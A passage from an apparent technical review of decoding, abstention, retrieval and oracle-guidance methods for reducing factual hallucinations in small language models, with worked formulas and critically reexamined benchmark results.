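In an appendix, Chuang and colleagues applied DoLa to GPT-2 Medium, which they list at 335 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 41.0 to 22.2 percent on FACTOR-News and from 31.6 to 20.9 percent on FACTOR-Wiki. Each question has four options, so both scores ended up below the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where GPT-2 Medium already scored poorly, DoLa lowered its scores by between 0.5 and 3.6 points.

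Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models have too little capacity to learn many facts. If so, the models' layers would differ too little, and subtracting one from another would remove most of the useful prediction without revealing any knowledge. They also point to autocontrastive decoding, an earlier method that contrasts layers in GPT-2 models of similar size. It made the text more varied and coherent, but its developers reported more hallucinations.

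A technical problem could also have contributed to the failure. Some models save parameters by using the same ones to read input tokens and to score output tokens. For one such model, MPT-7B, Chuang and colleagues excluded the lowest layer from the contrast because connecting it directly to the output mostly reproduces the input token. GPT-2 and many newer small models also share these parameters, but they don't report excluding the layer for GPT-2 in the appendix. Repeating the test without the lowest layer would show whether the failure comes from the model's size.

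Later tests on larger models also cast doubt on the capacity explanation. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) ran DoLa on LLaMA3-8B and the older LLaMA2-7B. It lowered LLaMA3-8B's results on all nine measures, including FACTOR-Wiki (57.8 to 54.5), while LLaMA2-7B gained slightly on the four measures of factuality and lost on the other five. If more knowledge made DoLa work better, LLaMA3-8B should have gained more, since it scores 65 percent on MMLU and LLaMA2-7B scores 46. Inference-time intervention didn't help LLaMA3-8B on the four factuality measures either.

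*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for three instruction-tuned models. With DoLa, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative fell from 44 to 39 percent for Llama-3.1 and from 40 to 34 percent for Qwen2.5, but rose from 42 to 43 percent for Mistral. DoLa's original gains may therefore be specific to the base models of 2023. These retests all used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how DoLa would affect a current model of 0.5 to 4 billion.

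### Restricting answers to a list of names

Retrieval-constrained decoding doesn't try to find the truth in the model's layers. It limits what the model can write. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, took 19,137 questions from YAGO, a curated database of facts, and proceeded in four steps:

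1. For a question such as what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a program looks up every material that YAGO lists for any object.
2. It arranges the names in a tree, in which names with the same beginning share a branch.
3. At each step, the model can choose only tokens that continue a branch. All others get a probability of zero.
4. After completing a name, the model either stops or writes a separator and begins another, since many questions have several answers.

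The score is the F1 of the names in each answer, and a name counts only if it exactly matches the one in YAGO. For two models, El Hamdani and colleagues also tried using the same tree of all 3.6 million suitable YAGO names for every question.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Any of 3.6 million names | Names that fit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.5 | – | 2.5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.2 | – | 3.8 |
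| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | – | 12.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 8.0 | – | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | – | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

With the fitting names, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.0 percent, slightly above the 32.3 percent the 70-billion model scored under ordinary decoding. The 3-billion model likewise outscored the 8-billion model under ordinary decoding. The method also improved the larger models, so each stayed well ahead of the smaller one when both used it.

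Some of the improvement is only in wording. With ordinary decoding, a model answered a question about the arch with "marble", which was true but counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". Another answer named the right broadcaster of a television series but put it in a full sentence. In other cases the constraint corrected a real mistake, such as by changing the stated language of an Indian series from Punjabi to Hindi.

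The tree of 3.6 million names comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. It gives the model almost no hint about the answer but makes it use YAGO's spelling and leave out explanations. This accounts for 8.3 of the 12.2 points that the 8-billion-parameter model gained, and for 3.5 of the 70-billion model's 13.7. The rest comes from narrowing the choice. When the list contains only materials, the model cannot answer with a place or an architect, so the question is more like a multiple-choice test. The model still needs knowledge to pick the right material, but the list also supplies some. Without that help, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.1, below the larger model's 32.3 under ordinary decoding.

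Even the 8.3 points reflect more than wording, since the large tree also blocks invented names. To separate the two effects, people would have to read the ordinary answers and mark those that are true but phrased differently. El Hamdani and colleagues cite an earlier study of legal questions that suggests how much wording could matter. Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 7.8 to 60.1 percent when the researchers replaced exact matching with hand-written rules that allowed for valid variations.

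The method reveals a little hidden knowledge in small models. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 5.1, more than the two smallest SmolLM2 models scored even with the list. Llama-3.2-3B did much better, but only about a quarter of the names it gave were correct. The steps above also make a model give at least one name, so a model that hasn't learned the answer has to guess.

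Giving a small model a list of possible answers in the prompt helps less than constraining its output to that list. SmolLM2-1.7B scored only 4.3 with the list in its prompt, lower than with no list. That comparison was meant to cover only questions with short lists, but most of the figures for constrained decoding are identical to those for the full set, so the two methods may have been tested on different questions. Constrained decoding is practical when the possible answers are known in advance, such as the products in a shop's catalogue.

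### Methods from 2026

Three methods from 2026 check the model's internal state for warning signs as it generates text. Their main results are for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about twice the size of the largest small language models.

DeLask, the method that Li and colleagues propose, partly skips layers that seem to reverse the model's progress towards an answer. It computes next-token probabilities at each layer, as DoLa does, and the change Δ from one layer to the next. If the similarity c between the changes at two successive layers falls below a slightly negative threshold (−0.15 in the best version), the method blends the later layer's activations with those of the layer before:

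hⱼ ← a·hⱼ + (1 − a)·hⱼ₋₁, where a = σ(βc)

Here c runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula is supposed to skip more of a layer when that layer reverses direction more sharply. But with the best value of β, 0.01, the share a is always between 0.497 and 0.5, so DeLask in effect averages the two layers.

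On LLaMA3-8B, DeLask raised accuracy from 39.7 to 41.7 percent on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, from 67.5 to 68.6 on FACTOR-News and from 71.6 to 72.7 on TriviaQA. The TruthfulQA gain is only about 16 questions out of 817. It comes from the best of several thresholds that Li and colleagues tried on the same questions, and the other thresholds gave gains of 0.2 to 1.2 points.

DESCAPE, the method in *Look Before You Leap*, uses a different signal. Ryu and colleagues switched off parts of several neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 12 to 18 mattered most. Tokens that state facts depended on these layers much more than words like "the" did, and hallucinated tokens more often showed unusually strong dependence. A small added network, called a probe, learns to estimate this dependence δ without switching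 anything off. The method then scores each candidate token:

score = log p − α · max(0, δ − τ) + bonus

A token loses points when δ exceeds the threshold τ and gets a fixed bonus when δ lies in a moderate range below it. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 44.4 to 48.5 percent for Llama-3.1, from 41.6 to 43.4 for Mistral and from 39.7 to 42.2 for Qwen2.5. On FActScore, Llama-3.1 rose from 47 to 67 percent, but the other two models gained less than one point. On one set of search questions, Llama-3.1's exact matches fell from 10.1 to 1.8 percent. An overlap score that gives credit for partial matches fell only from 25.2 to 23.4, so much of the drop in exact matches may be due to a change in phrasing.

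Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, report the largest gains, but mostly on a different problem. Their method gives each candidate token a score,

0.6 × similarity to the text so far + 0.4 × probability

and discards tokens that score below 0.4. It then groups the remaining tokens into segments, rewrites weak ones and answers "cannot answer" if the result still looks unreliable. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 on seven datasets rose from 28 to 51 percent.

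The prompts included an instruction to rely on the supplied text, so these tests measure faithfulness to that text more than factuality. Similarity to earlier text can keep a model on topic, but "Jeddah" fits a passage about Saudi Arabia about as well as "Riyadh" does. The prompts also specified the answer format, and F1 measures word overlap, so some of the gain may again come from wording.

### Would greedy decoding do as well?

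Many papers compare a new method with ordinary sampling. If the method also makes sampling less random, greedy decoding alone might have produced the same improvement. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues found this problem in models that describe images (*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, July 2026). The contrastive methods they tested run one model twice, once normally and once with a disturbance such as noise added to the image, then combine the logits with the same formula that Wang and colleagues give for contrasting two predictions. The disturbed run is supposed to hallucinate more, so subtracting its logits should remove hallucinations.

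Bendre and colleagues had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters describe 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the photograph. The cut-off is the same as DoLa's, and both contrastive methods normally include it.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
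| Contrast with the least useful parts of the image | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the fewest errors on every model. In five of the six comparisons, the cut-off did better alone than with the contrast added. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size on LLaVA, the error rate fell from 57.2 to 51.4 percent for the noisy-image method and barely changed for the other. They also found that both methods raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than they lowered them. In these tests, the contrast added no useful information about what was in the picture.

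The objection doesn't apply directly to text. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without DoLa when the LLaMA models wrote answers to TruthfulQA, so less randomness cannot explain those gains. FACTOR involves no sampling. Their chatbot test did use sampling, so the objection could apply there. They also ran a control, somewhat like the random noise, in which DoLa contrasted the final layer with a randomly chosen one. For the three larger models, this was worse than no contrast. For LLaMA-7B, the smallest, it raised FACTOR-News from 58.3 to 60.0 percent, almost half of DoLa's improvement, so the choice of layer explains only part of that gain.

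Lee and colleagues also report results for greedy decoding, and factual-nucleus sampling, their method, isn't meant to make fewer errors than that. It is useful when a text needs variety. For short factual answers, where repetition is less of a problem, greedy decoding is the obvious first choice for a small model.

DESCAPE needs a different comparison because it uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers and continues the most probable ones. Ryu and colleagues report results for beam search alone, and on TruthfulQA it accounts for 1.0 of Mistral's 1.8-point gain and 1.8 of Qwen2.5's 2.5-point gain. Only Llama-3.1 gets most of its gain, 3.6 of 4.1 points, when DESCAPE adds its signal to beam search.

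## What can be done when a small model does not know the fact?

A small model that never learned a fact can decline to answer, read the fact in a document or get help from a larger model. Declining requires no other model, and training has improved it more clearly than decoding methods have. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained to estimate its own confidence was still confidently wrong on at least 40 percent of the questions in a hard factual test. A document can supply the missing fact, though some small models are poor at detecting when the document doesn't contain it. In a July 2026 experiment, guidance from a larger model removed 35 to 74 percent of later false claims, but the larger model had to run alongside the small one.

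### How much a small model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they could calculate how much information the text contained and measure how much of it each model had learned.

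At two bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. A fact with a million equally likely values takes about 20 bits to store, so the model could hold at most about 100 million such facts. Wikidata, a public database, listed roughly 118 million people, places and other entities in August 2025 (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *KGHaluBench*). Storing three such facts about each entity would take about 7 billion bits, or 3.5 times the model's capacity.

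The estimate of two bits per parameter assumes that the model sees each fact about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter, and many facts on the web appear far less often than that. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not lower capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, as developers often do for phones, reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A real model also has to learn grammar, style and reasoning from the same text. Two bits is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary small model achieves.

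A model that gives a wrong answer may give the right one on another attempt, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, asked ten base models 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each. They studied the questions that a model answered correctly on only some attempts. The correct answers resembled one another more than the wrong ones did. Using 30 to 50 labeled answers, the researchers could sort the rest as correct or wrong with an F1 score above 90 percent.

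This is little help to someone who asks a question once, since anyone who can label 30 answers to it already knows the right one. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so none is small in the sense used here. But the experiment shows that some hallucinations happen because the model fails to retrieve a fact it has learned, and better decoding may correct those.

### Facts that appear only once

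Even a model with unlimited capacity would make some errors if its only training were to predict text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit for arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, which no general rule can predict. The limit applies to calibrated models. In their sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability also make up, on average, that share of natural text. With a probability of at least 99 percent over possible training sets,

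hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. Each document contains at most one fact. F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind. H is usually so much larger than F that the third term is close to zero, and the fourth is tiny for a large corpus.

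The reasoning behind M comes from an old method for estimating how much of a population is still unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the facts in a corpus appear only once, about 20 percent of the facts in further text from the same source will be new. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20 percent probability to statements that were not in the corpus. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the new statements it generates are false.

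The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for a model with one billion parameters as for one with a trillion. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the miscalibration. Each question has at least E possible wrong answers. For birthdays, E is 364, so if s is 20 percent and N is one billion, the error rate is at least 18.9 percent minus δ. With only one million examples, that minimum falls to 7.7 percent minus δ, because the third term, which shrinks as N grows, is much larger.

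Model size can still matter for facts that appear often. Kalai and colleagues derived a second limit, which depends on how well the best possible model of a given type can distinguish valid statements from errors. They illustrate it with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence starts with "She" and "He" equally often, the model gets the ending wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

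A small model may face a similar limit when it has too few parameters to store all the common facts in its training data. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as a possible cause of invented references. Their limit for facts seen once would not explain these errors, because most published articles appear several times on the web. A larger model could avoid such errors, but it would have no advantage on a birthday that nobody could work out from the training text.

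Neither result makes hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a list of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text poorly, and base models are trained to predict such text. Further training can reduce a base model's false statements by giving up some of its calibration.

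### When a model should decline

Most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer, while the tenth sometimes gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and declining earns zero. If a model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

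p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore does best if it answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would actually correspond to t = 0.67.)

| Probability that the answer is correct | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Best choice |
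|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | Decline |
| 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.40 | Decline |

The change in scoring matters most for a model that lacks many facts. Suppose a small model accurately estimates that it has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 20 questions and a 10 percent chance on each of another 80. If it answers everything, it gets 27 right and 73 wrong on average. If it declines the 80, it gets 19 right and one wrong. An ordinary test gives 27 points for answering everything and 19 for declining the 80. With the penalty of three points per wrong answer, the scores are −192 and 16.

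The rule works only if the model can estimate p. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanies the paper, argues that this can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can simply say it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

The example is plausible for subjects that are entirely missing from a small model, but every model also has subjects it has only partly learned. Measurements don't show a general advantage for small models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger model in each family was generally better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. On AA-Omniscience, the rate of guessing neither rose nor fell consistently with size.

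### Equal knowledge but different caution

Robertson and colleagues' benchmark shows how much hallucination can depend on willingness to decline. A program picks a random person, place or other entity from Wikidata and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as occupation, place of birth and children. It first checks whether the answer matches the entity's Wikipedia description, then checks the three details. Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions. Two of the smallest, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, gave a matching description equally often:

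| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Declined | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of answers given | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Requested details wrong or missing in matching answers | 52.5% | 51.7% |

Llama declined almost a third of the questions and hallucinated about half as often as Gemma. It gave as many matching answers as Gemma, so declining questions led to no visible loss of matching answers in this comparison. But Llama may have declined some questions it could have answered, in which case it could answer more than Gemma and the two models are not perfectly matched. The automatic check of descriptions agreed with human judgement 79 percent of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors in the check are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 percentage points.

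Both models ran with their default settings and no special decoding method, so the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them. Declining whole questions also has limits. As the last row of the table shows, about half of the requested details were wrong or missing even when an answer described the right entity.

A model can decline often and still answer questions it should have declined. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b declined 56 percent of the questions and hallucinated on about half of the rest, so only about 22 percent of its responses matched the description. It was more cautious than Llama and less informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini each declined about half of the questions but hallucinated on only 13 and 8 percent of those they attempted.

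When a model declines unnecessarily, the user has to look for the answer elsewhere. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines should at least point the user to reliable information. Their scoring may encourage too much caution, because declining earns one of the three available points. A model that declined every question would score 33 percent before the adjustment for difficulty, while Llama and Gemma scored 29 and 20 percent after it.

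### Training a small model to state its confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct to judge when it is likely to be right. They first tried the scoring rule directly, giving the model a random threshold t with every training question and applying the penalty for wrong answers. But the model declined to answer too often, even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it hardly reacted to the threshold.

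They then had the model state a confidence p with each answer. A simple program compares p with the user's threshold and shows either the answer or "I don't know". For training, Wu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 2t − 1, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. Averaging these rescaled rewards over all thresholds gives

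reward = 2pv − p²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30 percent, but −0.27 if it states 90 percent. Honest confidence therefore earns the most, and better answers raise the reward further.

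The model trained only on mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and measured how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improved when the model could decline to answer. They averaged over all thresholds and took the logarithm of the improvement. One trained version gained 0.806 and GPT-5 gained 0.207, so the ratio rose by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

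GPT-5 was still more reliable than the small model, though the small model gained more from declining to answer. The small model solved 38.5 percent of the problems, or about 0.6 correct answers for every wrong one, and declining raised that ratio to 1.4. GPT-5 solved 68 percent, and its ratio rose from 2.1 to 2.6.

SimpleQA was a harder test of whether the skill would carry over to facts. It consists of short questions about little-known facts, which the training had not covered. Calibration error measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a model made the right decision at a threshold of 0.5, either by answering correctly or declining when its answer was wrong.

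| Model | Accuracy without declining | Calibration error | Right decisions at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 54.7% |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 72.9% |

Wu and colleagues describe the trained model's calibration error as on par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The error is close to Gemini's, but 1.5 times Grok 4's and more than four times GPT-5's. All three larger models are from 2025, so the comparison doesn't include the strongest models of 2026.

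The absolute error matters more to a user. The small model was right 5.8 percent of the time, so stating zero confidence on every question would have given it a calibration error of only about 0.06. Its actual error of 0.459 suggests that it was often far too confident. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it made the wrong choice between answering and declining on 46 percent of the questions. At most 5.8 percent were questions it declined but could have answered correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at least 40 percent.

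The training still made a large difference, since by the same calculation the original model answered at least 79 percent of the questions wrongly. Training also improved the model's confidence scores. Given one of its correct answers and one of its wrong ones, the trained model was more confident in the correct one 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent before training, 66 percent for Grok 4 and 84 percent for GPT-5. A higher confidence threshold could therefore remove more wrong answers, but it would also remove some of the few correct ones.

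In a long answer, marking individual claims makes more sense than declining the whole response. Wu and colleagues tried this on mathematical solutions, with training data that labeled only the final result as right or wrong. When they multiplied the confidences of all the steps, the product could look reasonable even if the confidence in each step was too high. Ten steps at 80 percent give a product of 11 percent, which may suit a wrong solution but doesn't reveal the faulty step. Using only the lowest confidence encouraged the model to identify the weakest step, and it separated correct from incorrect steps better.

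### Declining without retraining the model

A model may contain a usable signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Just before the model's first word, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the logit of the most likely token that begins a reply such as "I don't know" from the logit of the most likely token that begins an answer. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

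In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a difference of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, meaning the best opening for an answer was about 26 times as likely as the best opening for declining. Across the ten models and three datasets, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Averages for individual models ranged from 11 percent for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41 percent for a Gemma model with 4 billion.

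Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small part of each model, typically about 5 percent of its attention heads and other components. Components in earlier layers raised the probability of answering, and later ones often lowered it, but not enough. Strengthening the later components barely helped. Even when the researchers amplified them a thousandfold, the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions they had answered before. Amplifying the earlier components tenfold almost stopped the models from declining answerable questions, a strong effect but the opposite of what is needed to make them decline unanswerable ones.

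A small classifier did better. It uses the activations of these components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and it cut unnecessary refusals to answer by a factor of 2.5. The correction happens during generation and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, but the classifier has to be trained on labelled examples.

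Some of these questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage that lacks the information needed to answer them. The classifier may be less reliable at recognising questions that do have an answer but one the small model never learned, such as a minor politician's birthplace.

Simpler methods need no access to activations. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to decline with a program that blocks unsupported answers. The program generates three answers and scores how well they agree, whether rephrasing the question changes the answer, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the three scores average below 0.45.

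On GPT-4o mini, the instruction lowered hallucinations from 38 percent to zero but made the model decline one of ten answerable questions. The program blocked no answerable questions but lowered hallucinations only to 20 percent. The experiment used just 50 questions and three older OpenAI models, so it is weak evidence about small models, though it suggests that instructions work less well on weaker models. In a second test without any supplied text, the models were supposed to decline all 100 questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so when instructed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 38.

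### Supplying a document

A small model that does not know a fact can be given a document that contains it. The model then has to find and repeat the fact instead of remembering it. Kalai and Vempala note that a database of facts can help even if it contains only the model's training text, because a model with limited capacity will not have stored all of it. Their lower limit on hallucination does not apply to answers that are unfaithful to a supplied document. A program can check an answer against the document and discard unsupported claims, but there may be nothing to check a remembered fact against.

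Models sometimes prefer what they remember to what the document states. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), counteracts this by running the same model with and without the document:

P = softmax(z_with + α(z_with − z_without))

This is the general contrast formula again, with the document as the only difference between the two predictions. Unlike DoLa's contrast between layers, it adds information from outside the model. Suppose that a football club has just replaced its manager, Silva, with Okafor. A model reads a report about the change and has to name the manager. With α = 1, the method gives:

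| Next token | Without the document | With the document | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Okafor | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Reyes | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The document raised the probability of "Okafor" twentyfold, but not enough to put it first. The contrast amplifies that increase, making "Okafor" clearly the most likely. The method needs no training or second model, but it does require a second run at every step.

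The contrast also raises the probability of the document's mistakes, such as a misprinted name, and does not check whether the document answers the question. If the report never names the manager but often mentions a club doctor called Haas, the report may raise the probability of "Haas", and the contrast would then raise it further.

Noticing that a document lacks the answer is a separate skill, and two of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets test it. In SQuAD 2.0, some questions seem answerable from the accompanying passage but are not. In MuSiQue, an unanswerable question requires several documents, one of which is missing. For each pair of an answerable and an unanswerable question, the researchers checked which one the model was more inclined to answer. Llama-3.2-3B preferred the answerable question only 64 percent of the time on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 9-billion-parameter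 Qwen model reached 91 percent on MuSiQue. These are the lowest and highest results across all models and datasets, but they come from different tests, so they do not isolate the effect of model size.

The low result matters for anyone who pairs a small model with a search tool. Even if the search usually finds the right document, the model has to detect when it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues also point out that training on ordinary tests still rewards a model for inventing an answer when the search finds nothing useful.

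Contradictory documents create another problem. Hintsanen gave the models ten questions with two conflicting sources each. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both picked one source and repeated it consistently, so the blocking program missed seven of the ten cases. Each answer was faithful to one of its sources, so it would have passed a check for faithfulness alone. When explicitly told to decline if the evidence was insufficient, both models declined all ten questions.

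These experiments show whether models decline to answer when they should, which is only part of being faithful. None of them measures how often a model with up to 4 billion parameters misreports a document that contains the answer. A full test would also give the model such documents and have people check every claim in its answers, with and without context-aware decoding.

### Guidance from a larger model

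When neither the small model nor a document contains the fact, a larger model may know it. Chakrabarti used one to adjust the small model's probabilities during long answers. The larger model, which he calls the oracle, scores the same possible tokens, and the disagreement about a token x is

δ(x) = log p_small(x) − log p_oracle(x)

A high δ means the small model gives the token a much higher probability than the oracle does. The average of δ weighted by the small model's probabilities, μ, measures the overall gap between the two models. The variance of δ shows how unevenly that gap is spread across tokens. Two models can give similar probabilities to most tokens and very different ones to a few, and an invented name is likely to be among those few.

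The intervention reduces the variance while keeping the average the same. It replaces the small model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_small(x) · exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

The squared term lowers the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from the average. A higher λ makes this stronger, and ν is then set so that the average of δ remains exactly μ. Suppose that a small model has written "The museum was founded by" and can choose from three tokens. Halving the variance requires λ = 0.79 and ν = 0.90:

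| Next token | Small model | Oracle | Disagreement δ | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.58 | −0.66 | 0.09 |
| Napoleon | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The intervention leaves the average disagreement at 0.37 but reduces the variance from 1.08 to 0.54. The unlikely founder loses almost half of its probability. "The", the token the oracle ranks highest, loses even more, because its disagreement is also far from the average. The intervention therefore favours tokens on which the two models differ by a typical amount, rather than copying the oracle.

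Chakrabarti kept the average fixed because, if the small model moved closer to the oracle, any improvement could come from the oracle's better knowledge. With the average unchanged, he attributes the improvement to the smaller variance. This doesn't fully rule out the effect of the oracle's knowledge, because the oracle still determines which tokens count as outliers and can mark a false name as one.

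The experiment started from answers that already contained a false claim. From that point on, the intervention acted wherever the two models disagreed strongly enough. In six models from three families, it lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 13 to 33 percentage points, a relative reduction of 35 to 74 percent. Two of the six were small Llama models, though they were tested on few examples. Answer length changed by no more than about 0.5 percent, so the models didn't avoid errors by writing less. A narrower version, which acted only between a false claim and the start of the next claim, still prevented 21 to 60 percent of the false claims that would have followed.

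Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling for this kind of correction, because the oracle both detects where to intervene and determines the new probabilities. A usable method would have to estimate the disagreement without the oracle, since an oracle that has to run anyway could write the answer itself. That estimate would presumably be less accurate. The published figures also use the most effective intervention strength for each model and leave out the first false claim, which the intervention did not prevent.

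### Why the model's own uncertainty is a weak warning

A method without an oracle would have to rely on signals from the small model, and these become weaker after the first mistake. Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, a common way to detect hallucinations. The model generates several answers, a program groups those with the same meaning, and the score is

−Σ P(group) · log P(group)

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the score is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

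For four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones that came directly after it:

| Model | First false claim | Following false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | −28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | −34% |

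The claims that followed were nearly four times as numerous, 10,900 against 2,858, so the warning was weakest where most of the errors were. A likely reason for the weak warning is that the model continues from its first mistake. For example, a model that is unsure where a chemist was born might wrongly pick Lyon. If it then has to name her university, nearly every sample repeats "Lyon" because it fits the wrong birthplace already in the text.

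The token probabilities show the same pattern. At the first false claim, both the model's uncertainty about the next token and its disagreement with the oracle rose sharply. The uncertainty halved within one token, but the disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. A model can therefore look confident again while it is still continuing from an error.

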